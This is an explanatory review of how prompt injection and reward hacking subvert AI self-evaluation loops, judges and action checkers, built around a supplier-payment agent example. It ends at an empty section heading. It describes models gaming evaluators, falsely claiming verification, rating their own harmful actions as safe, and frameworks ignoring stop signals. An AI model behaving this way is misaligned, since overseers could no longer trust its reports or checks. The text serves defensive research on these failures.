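# How crafted inputs and reward hacking subvert AI self-evaluation, and how well defences work

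## What reflection modules are and how crafted text reaches them

A large language model is a program that predicts the next words in a text. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The model's output can trigger a tool, such as a web search or a bank transfer, and the tool's result is added to the model's input for the next step. Many of these systems also use a model to check, for instance, whether a plan makes sense or an answer is correct before they proceed. A *reflection module* is any step in which a model evaluates a plan, answer or action and its verdict can change what happens next. When a model judges its own output, the step is *self-evaluation*.

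Such checks make ordinary mistakes, but two causes of failure are more troubling because they push the mistakes in a particular direction. Outsiders can plant text that sways the check, and when developers optimise a model against a check, the model can come to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts.

Suppose a clerk at a firm asks an agent to pay a supplier. The agent reads the amount owed and the bank details in the supplier's latest email, then drafts a plan to match the invoice to the purchase order, schedule the transfer, and file the receipt. It reviews the plan before carrying it out. The email came from outside the firm, but its text influences both the plan and, by several routes, the review.

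### Loops that plan, criticise and revise

The agent's basic loop goes back to ReAct. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. At step $t$ the model chooses its next move from a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is just the running record of every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far. A thought counts as an action with no effect on the outside world; it joins the record, and the model reads it at later steps. In the payment case the email is an observation, a note that the invoice falls due on Friday is a thought, and a query to the purchase-order database is an action.

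ReAct has no separate reviewer, but it put outside observations and the model's own reasoning into a single record, which later systems with reviewers kept. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier trained agents in a household text game and 10 points higher on a simulated shopping site. The tests involved no attacker, but unhelpful outside text could still disrupt the reasoning. Of the failed question-answering runs that Yao and colleagues examined by hand, 23% failed because searches returned nothing useful.

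Explicit self-criticism came with Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. Here one model $M$ plays every part. It writes a draft $y_0$ for a task $x$, then reads the draft and writes feedback on it, then revises:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $\|$ means joining texts end to end, and each $p$ is a prompt that tells the model which role to take. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Across seven tasks, the method improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

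Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0.2 points or less. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, the feedback passed roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to faulty reasoning that looks consistent. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

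*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components and adds a memory. An Actor attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the attempt. A Self-Reflection model reads both the attempt and the score, then writes a short lesson to memory, which usually holds one to three lessons. The Actor reads these before its next attempt, and the loop repeats until the Evaluator accepts an attempt. In the payment case, if a first transfer bounced, the agent might store the lesson that it should use the bank details in the latest email instead of those on file, which is sensible if the email is genuine.

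The Evaluator can be a hand-written rule instead of a language model. In the household game, one such rule triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. Reflexion also used Evaluators that read prose. The wording of an email can strongly influence these, though it has no direct effect on a count of repeated actions.

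### Judges and action checkers

A *judge* is a language model that scores or approves text. Developers use judges to compare systems and to filter outputs, and also as a source of reward in training. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C),$$

where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items under evaluation, $C$ is the context (the instructions, criteria and any examples), and $R$ is the result. With one item the judge gives a score, with two it states a preference, and with more it can produce a ranking. So a judge might rate the payment plan from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two plans. The notation keeps the criteria $C$ apart from the material $X$. The model receives both joined together in its input, and that is a good part of the trouble.

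The *false-positive rate* of a judge is the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct. For example, ChatGPT's critique had a false-positive rate of three quarters on mathematical answers. Security papers often use the same term for the reverse error. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) uses "false positive" to mean a harmless task that the check flags. A judge with a low rate by Wang's measure may still accept many bad plans.

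An action checker is a narrower kind of judge that looks at one proposed action, such as a transfer of £4,200 to a given account, and approves or blocks it before it runs. Several companies now ship action checkers in their products. A checker's warning only has an effect if there is *enforcement*, a rule that makes the system act on the warning, for example by halting. Wang inspected five agent frameworks and found that all of them treated the reviewer's output as advice, logging the safety flag and then going on to the next round of planning.

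### A quality tool in a security role

Wang argues that the rule is missing because reflection loops were introduced to improve task performance and their designers never tested them against an adversary. The original papers support this. Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on tasks such as dialogue and code optimisation, where the worst outcome is a poor draft. Shinn and colleagues said that their method relied on the model's ability to evaluate itself and had no formal guarantee of success. Wang also calls self-critique the default safety mechanism in deployed agents. Five frameworks are thin evidence for so broad a claim, but they do show that widely used software lacks the rule.

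Newer work still uses reflection to find causes of task failure. *PreFlect* (2026) has a model criticise the plan before anything runs. Its prompt instructs the model to list at most two critical errors that would make the task fail, and to ignore minor ones. A plan that sends money to a thief's account may run without errors, so a review that looks for causes of failure would not necessarily catch it.

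Other researchers now directly train agents to use reflection for security. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an expert model writes reasoning that restates the user's goal, identifies any planted instruction in the agent's observations, and compares the correct action with worse or hijacked ones. The agent then learns from this reasoning. The expert model is given the correct action, but an agent reading a real email has to work it out from a history that already contains the planted text.

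### Prompt injection: text from an outsider

*Prompt injection* is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies it by who the attacker is. In *direct* injection, the system's own user types instructions that compete with those of the application's designer, as when the clerk tries to get round a spending limit that the designer set. In *indirect* injection, a third party puts the text in a web page, file or tool result, and the user is often the victim. An example is a sentence in the email that redirects the payment.

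In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They described several ways to deliver the injected text, including placing it on a public page for a search to retrieve and emailing it to an assistant that reads the inbox.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a case closer to reflection, in which a model judges the document that contains the attack. A recruiter's system asks the model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

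The post contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse". Models don't obey every order they read, and training and careful marking of outside text make injection harder, but David C doubts that these measures can ever rule it out.

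Nor can the agent simply ignore the email, since it has to learn the amount from it. The email is evidence, and a review without the evidence would be worthless. Its text can enter the review at six points:

1. The email sits in the agent's record as an observation. A reviewer that receives the whole record reads it word for word.
2. The plan repeats parts of the email, such as the account number and perhaps the reason for a change of bank. A reviewer that sees only the plan still reads those. Wang's main experiments assume something stronger, an attacker who can write a step into the plan and have it reappear after every revision. An email's sender would first have to get the planning model to write that step.
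3. Earlier drafts and critiques carry the email's wording forward, because Self-Refine keeps all of them in the prompt.
4. A stored lesson can preserve a claim from the email after the email itself has gone. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could persist across sessions once a system copied it into memory.
5. The reviewer may fetch evidence of its own. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a method called CRITIC, which consults a tool such as a search engine before it accepts a revision. This keeps the model from merely confirming itself. It also brings in more outside text, and the supplier may control the website that the search finds.
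6. The proposed transfer has fields of its own, such as a payment reference and a stated purpose. The agent may fill them from the email, and the action checker reads them.

The usual measure of such attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. Often another judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. Wang used two language models to decide, from the original task and the final plan, whether the attacker had achieved the goal. The two models' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so their judgements add some noise to the measured success rate.

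### Reward hacking: no outsider needed

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure being optimised without doing what its designers meant it to capture. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition. It compares a true reward with a proxy, an imperfect substitute that a developer can compute, and calls the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. People usually use the term more broadly, to also include cases where the score rises while quality stays flat.

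Suppose the supplier is honest and the email contains only an invoice. The firm wants better plans, so it tunes the agent on the reviewer's approvals. Plans that say the bank details have been verified happen to pass more often, so the tuning favours that sentence, and eventually the agent writes it whether or not it has verified anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that this can happen without anyone intending it, because the optimiser needs no representation of the evaluator's weakness, only that high-scoring outputs survive. In a similar production case that Wahi reports, a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of rationales that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

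The pressure can come from training, which changes the model's weights, or from feedback while the model is in use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a long training run in which a model's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator.

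The other kind can arise inside a reflection loop. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays and judge them over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who found that the essays got worse in the last round. An identical judge that saw each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the humans', so the inflation seems to have come from that history. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Both models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) found considerable reward hacking of this sort when current models received feedback from faulty tests of their code.

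Injection and reward hacking both work because the text being judged can influence the judgement. The sentence about verified bank details could have come from a forged email or from months of tuning, and a reviewer that reads only the plan cannot tell which. The causes still differ in ways that matter for defence. An outside attacker has a goal and picks the moment, but usually has to guess how the check works. Optimisation only pushes up the score, and it does so over a great many attempts against the actual check the firm uses. A filter on incoming email does nothing about reward hacking. Adding a second model as reviewer may help less than hoped with either problem, since NIST warns that model-based detectors can be attacked themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

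### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible randomised policy is allowed, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. This is a strong reason to distrust any claim of a perfect proxy, but the proof doesn't show how often a particular judge fails on a particular task.

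A fixed test estimates how well a check works by running a set collection of attacks or bad answers past it and counting the failures. This makes checks easy to compare, but because the collection does not change, a checker may do well on stock examples and badly on output that the same model has just generated. Only *on-policy evaluation*, which uses that fresh output, would reveal the difference. Training runs add the optimisation pressure that a fixed test lacks. They can show that optimisation finds a flaw in a given grader, and a comparison run with a repaired grader can show what prevents it. How far the result applies to other models and longer runs is usually a matter of judgement.

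An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and revises the attack to beat it. Tests with such attackers are the most informative about security. One reliable break refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but a failure to break it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. NIST says that people who propose a defence should try to defeat it themselves, and observes that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee.

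Field reports show that failures happen outside the laboratory, including ones no one would have thought to put in a test set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a middling 3 for every rating. Because human graders also tended towards the middle, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the altered prompt as its best version. The report is a poor guide to how often such failures occur, because Wahi's test suites held between 9 and 100 cases, the pass rates came from single runs, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories in the benchmark behind this episode.

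## Simple models of when a check fails

A review of the payment plan stops a theft only if the reviewer flags the plan and the surrounding software then acts on the flag. Let $d$ (detection) be the probability that the reviewer flags an attack, and let $e$ (enforcement) be the probability that the system halts after a flag. The system then halts a share $d \cdot e$ of attacks.

### Detection and enforcement

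From this Wang derives a lower bound on the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} \geq 1 - d \cdot e.$$

If $e = 0$, the right-hand side is 1 whatever the value of $d$, so a better detector makes no difference.

Wang's own measurements violate the bound. In an experiment that planted a malicious step in an agent's plan, attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the system only logged flags, and 10.8% of the time when a flag halted the run. Wang puts $d$ at about 0.71, without explaining how to measure it. The bound then requires a success rate near 100% when $e$ is close to 0, and at least 29% when $e = 1$. Both measured rates are well below these minimums, yet Wang treats the 10.8% result as confirmation because it is below 29%.

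The problem is that the proof assumes every attack the system fails to halt does its harm. In practice many of these attacks fail anyway. For instance, the agent may abandon the task or end up with a plan that doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. Wang attributes the gap to agents that sometimes stop on their own, which would make $e$ slightly more than zero even without a halting rule. But $e$ would have to be about 0.73 for $1 - 0.71e$ to equal 0.483, and no value of $e$ brings the bound below 29%.

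A better formula multiplies by $s$, the success rate with no halting at all:

$$\text{ASR} = s\,(1 - d \cdot e).$$

With $s = 0.483$, $d = 0.71$ and $e = 1$, this gives 14%. The measured value is 10.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 15%, which includes 14% but not 29%.

This fit is reasonable but only weakly supports the formula. The formula assumes that the reviewer flags attacks that would have worked as often as attacks that would have failed anyway. If it flagged 78% of those that would have worked, the prediction would be about 10.6%, close to the measured rate. The pooled figures also mix very different models. In separate runs on GPT-5.4, halting cut attack success from 58% to 2%, which implies that $d \cdot e$ was about 0.97. Wang traces the successes that remained in the pool to open-weight models (those anyone can download) whose flags never triggered a halt, so a single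 $d$ of 0.71 probably describes neither those models nor GPT-5.4.

Wang's practical point still holds after the correction. With $s = 0.483$, raising $d$ from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts attack success from 14% to 5% if every flag causes a halt, but only from 31% to 27% if half of them do. Enforcement can be partial even where developers have built it in. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in 215 of 1,200 live runs, agent frameworks went ahead with an action that their stop or approval functions were supposed to hold back.

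The formula also leaves out harmless tasks. A reviewer that flags everything has $d = 1$, but with full enforcement it would block all payments by the clerk's firm, including legitimate ones.

### Adding a second checker

If one reviewer misses some attacks, the obvious remedy is to add another and halt when either raises a flag. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. Suppose each checker misses a share $m$ of attacks, and their misses have correlation $r$. This is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two checkers miss exactly the same attacks. The share that both miss is

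$$m^2 + r\,m(1 - m).$$

The $m^2$ term is the probability that independent checkers would both miss an attack. The rest is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables that each equal "miss" with probability $m$. With $m = 0.1$, adding the second checker cuts missed attacks from 10% to 1% if $r = 0$, but only to 5.5% if $r = 0.5$. It also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly stops 5% of harmless payments, the pair can stop nearly 10%.

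Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checkers missed the same actions, using 560 proposed agent actions that should be blocked. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, which implies an $r$ of about 0.43. A judge paired with 174 text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%.

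Yang's results do not show that pattern-matching rules are a sufficient defence. The study found no correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but its data were too sparse to establish that they fail independently. On a separate collection, mostly about cloud systems that the default rules did not cover, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. The study also included nobody trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knows them can write an action that matches none.

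Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers share no flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, and each checker independently misses half of those but catches all the easy ones. Each checker then misses 10% of attacks. Both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 5% of all attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were uncorrelated. Yang estimated that difficulty of this kind accounts for between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured and what counts as a miss.

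The cause matters to a firm choosing a second checker, because changing supplier won't help much if every company's model finds the same attacks hard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli converted the average correlation $\bar r$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

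$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

With $k = 9$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar r = 0.39$, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more similar judges can never raise it above $1/\bar r$, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting on the main dataset. This may differ from Yang's figures because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and Yang by how often other checkers got it wrong. Some items may be easy for people and hard for nearly every model. Some evidence suggests that variety among judges helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within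 a model family and 0.34 between families. Even so, its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Wang found that review by another company's model let through more attacks (10.3%) than review by the agent's own model (4.5%), and attributes this to blind spots that the models share through similar training. Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, because two models with identical blind spots would let through the same attacks. The other company's model must have missed attacks that the agent's own model would have caught.

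A second review by the same model also helps less than one might hope. With halting switched on, one type of planted step was still active in 7.2% of Wang's runs at the first round of review, 4.6% at the second and 3.9% at the third. If each later round had caught 71% of those that remained, the figures would have been about 2% at the second round and 0.6% at the third.

Measuring $r$ gets harder as checkers improve. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that the correlation is undefined if one safeguard never fails. In one of its tests, a guard model blocked 96% of attacked prompts, which left too few failures for a useful estimate. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

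### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also just try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one independent attempt gets past the check is about 63% over 100 attempts, and it passes 50% at the 69th. A check that stops 99% of attacks may therefore offer little protection to a system that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

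Real attempts are not that independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which ran strong injections against what is now an older Anthropic model. The measured rates fall increasingly short of the formula:

| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
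| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially on any one problem, but the average failure rate over many problems falls far more slowly if some of them have tiny success rates. In an extreme case, a 1% average could come from attempts that succeed 10% of the time on a tenth of targets and never on the rest. A hundred attempts on each target would then break about 10% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every target had a 1% success rate.

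If success rates are fixed and attempts on each target are independent, the simple formula gives an upper limit on the average chance of success, because differences between targets can only lower that average. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed this limit. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) considers a case in which a defence, once broken, stays broken for all later attempts. It also notes that every attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. If each forged invoice succeeds 1% of the time, and the clerk spots 5% of the failures and blocks the sender for good, the sender's eventual chance of success is only about 17%, however many invoices they send. Someone who sends one invoice to each of a hundred firms avoids most of the risk of being blocked before one succeeds, unless the firms share information.

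### Rates that do not stay fixed

So far $s$, $d$, $m$ and $p$ have been constants, but each is an average over a particular set of attacks on a particular version of a model, and it can change when either does. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested several models with the same planted instructions. Claude refused all 26 blatant ones and the current GPT-5.6 models refused all 30, but earlier GPT and Gemini configurations complied in 18 of 36 and 27 of 36 cases. These are differences in $s$, since they concern whether the agent obeys the text, and a firm could change its $s$ by switching supplier without changing its own code. Checkers vary too. When Yang repeated the action test with a newer version of one judge and slightly different instructions, the judge's miss rate rose from 6.8% to 17.0%.

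Attackers can change the rates on purpose. A thief who can test drafts on the same checker will send one that passes, so $d$ is close to zero for that email even if the checker catches 95% of a standard test set.

Training can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of plans that skip the bank check if they lack the sentence claiming that the details have been verified, and 50% if they contain it. If one in fifty of these bad plans contains the sentence, the judge's false-positive rate is about 3%. If training leads the agent to write it every time, the rate rises to 50%, even though the judge has not changed.

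### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define the problem by comparing policies in pairs. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ the same for the proxy. The proxy is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

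In other words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both measures, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

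This is the idea behind their impossibility result. Randomising between deterministic policies fills in the values between them, so the proxy and the true reward will put some pair of mixtures in opposite orders unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite set of policies, though, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

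Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable whenever hacking is possible, however unlikely, even if training would never come across the pair of policies that makes it hackable. It also treats missed opportunities the same as harmful shortcuts. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that ignores this possibility is not a serious concern.

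*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The firm's agent would therefore be hacking if tuning made it handle payments worse, but not if its approvals rose while its handling of payments got no worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as the less strict of the two.

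### Quality, bias and noise in a judge's score

The definition leaves open why training would find the bad policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score for an output $y$ into

$$\text{score}(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Bias here means a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or flattery.

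A constant bias doesn't change the ranking, since a judge that adds two points to every score still puts the best plan first. Bias can change the ranking when it differs between outputs. Suppose one plan checks the bank details and has quality 7 with no bias in its favour, while another only claims to check them and has quality 5 with a bias of 3. The judge ranks the second plan first, with a score of 8 to 7, even though it is worse.

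Now suppose an optimiser keeps whichever drafts score highest. If the three components vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of a high score that comes from bias is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that component across drafts. With variances of 1 for quality, 1 for bias and 0.5 for noise, a draft that scores 5 points above average owes 2 points to quality, 2 to bias and 1 to luck. The luck does not carry over to the next draft, because the noise is different each time. The bias does, since the judge rewards the same habit again and again, so training strengthens it along with quality.

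Early on, quality and bias may well rise together. But checking an account takes far more work than adding a sentence, so once the model has made the easy improvements, increasing bias may be the easiest way left to raise the score. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage at which average bias is increasing while average true quality is flat or falling.

To test whether training can increasingly exploit a judge's bias, researchers added a bias to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the output had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the combined score kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell, which shows that such exploitation can occur. Whether biases in real judges simply add to quality remains untested, because the researchers constructed the reward that way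 and their stand-in for true quality was a model's score with its own biases.

No hacking appeared in the other two settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model hardly ever produced the rewarded feature, so training had little to reinforce. If so, the harm a judge's bias does in training depends partly on how often the model happens to trigger it.

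## Experiments on models that judge their own output

The formula that splits a judge's score into quality, bias and noise assumes that the bias for a given output is the same wherever the judge reads it. That assumption can fail when a model judges itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier move in the conversation than when the same action appears in a new conversation. They call this difference *self-attribution bias*.

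### One action, two contexts

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns by the user and the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate actions in three formats. In the baseline, the action appears in a user turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in an assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces both the action and the rating in one response. The clerk's agent is in the previous-turn format if it drafts a payment plan and the software then prompts it to rate the plan's risk. Copying the plan into an empty chat and requesting the rating there gives the baseline.

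The researchers tested ten models, none newer than GPT-5, on code and computer use. In the main coding test, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs in which automated tests decide whether a patch works. They then rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale. To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating $r$ than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

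$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. So the judge put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the fresh context, and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

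In a fresh context, the judge could tell the working patches from the broken ones almost perfectly, so its errors in the other formats did not come from a lack of ability. But these numbers cover a single judge, and the paper is inconsistent about which one. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but the caption of the matching plot has GPT-5 rating its own code. Across the study, every model showed the bias, though not in every setting.

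A second coding test involved prompt injection. The researchers planted fake maintainers' notes in the code files' comments to steer the model towards insecure code. They kept only the patches where the model had complied, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve a patch when the patch was presented as its own work. Every attack in this sample had already worked on the model that wrote the code, so the result concerns the detection rate $d$ for successful attacks, the rate that matters most. If a reviewer in a fresh context approved 10% of such patches, a fivefold increase would cut $d$ from 0.9 to 0.5.

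The computer-use tests had no automated way to decide the right answer, but some of the shifts in ratings were large enough to be clear without one. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had made the disclosure itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models rated a click on a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to make it. Some models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, and Khullar and colleagues excluded those cases, so the computer-use results cover only cases where the model accepted the premise.

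### What triggers the leniency

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on how risky it rated the code. The researchers kept insecure patches in the user's turn and changed only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model or nobody in particular. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell much further when the patch was in the model's own turn.

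Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the code-risk test and found that the bias did not shrink steadily as reasoning increased. It weakened in some cases with longer reasoning, perhaps because the added text made the conversation less like the one that had produced the patch.

They also had each model rate the other models' code in the same formats. The gap between the baseline and the previous-turn format was largest when a model rated its own code, and often disappeared when it rated another model's. Something in the text itself must therefore matter, because a format that only made judges more generous would have produced about the same gap for all code. The experiments don't identify what it is. The model might recognise its own style, or it might find its own choices plausible when it reads them as part of a conversation it is continuing.

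In the injection test, a model that writes and reviews a patch in one response still has the planted comment in its input, so the comment may also influence the review directly. This is the first of the six routes by which the supplier's email can reach the reviewer. This direct influence probably does not explain the whole effect, since the bias in the code-risk test was also strongest when models judged their own patches. However, the published comparisons do not separate the comment's influence from the models' bias toward their own patches.

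The results were less consistent outside coding. In 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not generated, self-attribution still shifted the ratings. The results were hard to interpret when models judged the harm in essays they had not written. The paper's text reports that shifts in the model's own favour were more common, but its ranking of average shifts shows seven of the ten models judging essays more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own. The evidence that models judge their own work leniently is much stronger for code they have just written than for text in general.

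### Why fixed examples overstate reliability

Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of good and bad examples, mostly from people or other models. In the coding test, such a set would not have revealed the problem. With code from another source, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on the model's own code. If the plot's caption is right, the judge also differed, because Claude Sonnet 4 rated the outside code and GPT-5 rated its own. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 between formats does not depend on that comparison.

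Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. Raising the firm's pass mark would fully offset the bias only if it added the same amount to every rating. Suppose bad plans score about 3 and good plans about 8 on the firm's test set, so it sets the pass mark at 6. If the agent's own bad plans score 6 or 7 and its good ones still score about 8, many bad plans will pass. Raising the mark to 8 would stop most of them but also block many legitimate payments.

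On-policy evaluation avoids this error, but it is harder. The evaluator has to establish whether each new output is good, and a test suite can do this for code but not for most office work. Serious failures may also be rare. If 1% of an agent's plans are bad, a thousand new plans contain about ten bad ones, too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. Fixed sets avoid this problem because they can contain as many bad examples as the developer wants. Khullar and colleagues also had few cases in which models took extremely harmful actions unprompted, and they did not test long sessions with many turns.

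Their remedy is to move the action into a new context before asking the model to judge it. A follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler to build, and it is cheaper to run because the system can reuse computation from earlier turns. Developers therefore have a reason to keep using this weaker format. It also matters whether the new context includes the agent's reasoning, and vendors differ on this.

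Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared fresh and same-session reviews of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 inserted errors. The measure was F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A fresh review scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh review and the single same-session review was not statistically significant, so this is weaker support for fresh contexts than the coding result. It may also be a poor test of self-attribution bias, because Song inserted the errors and the bias is strongest when the model made the mistakes itself.

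### Preferring one's own work

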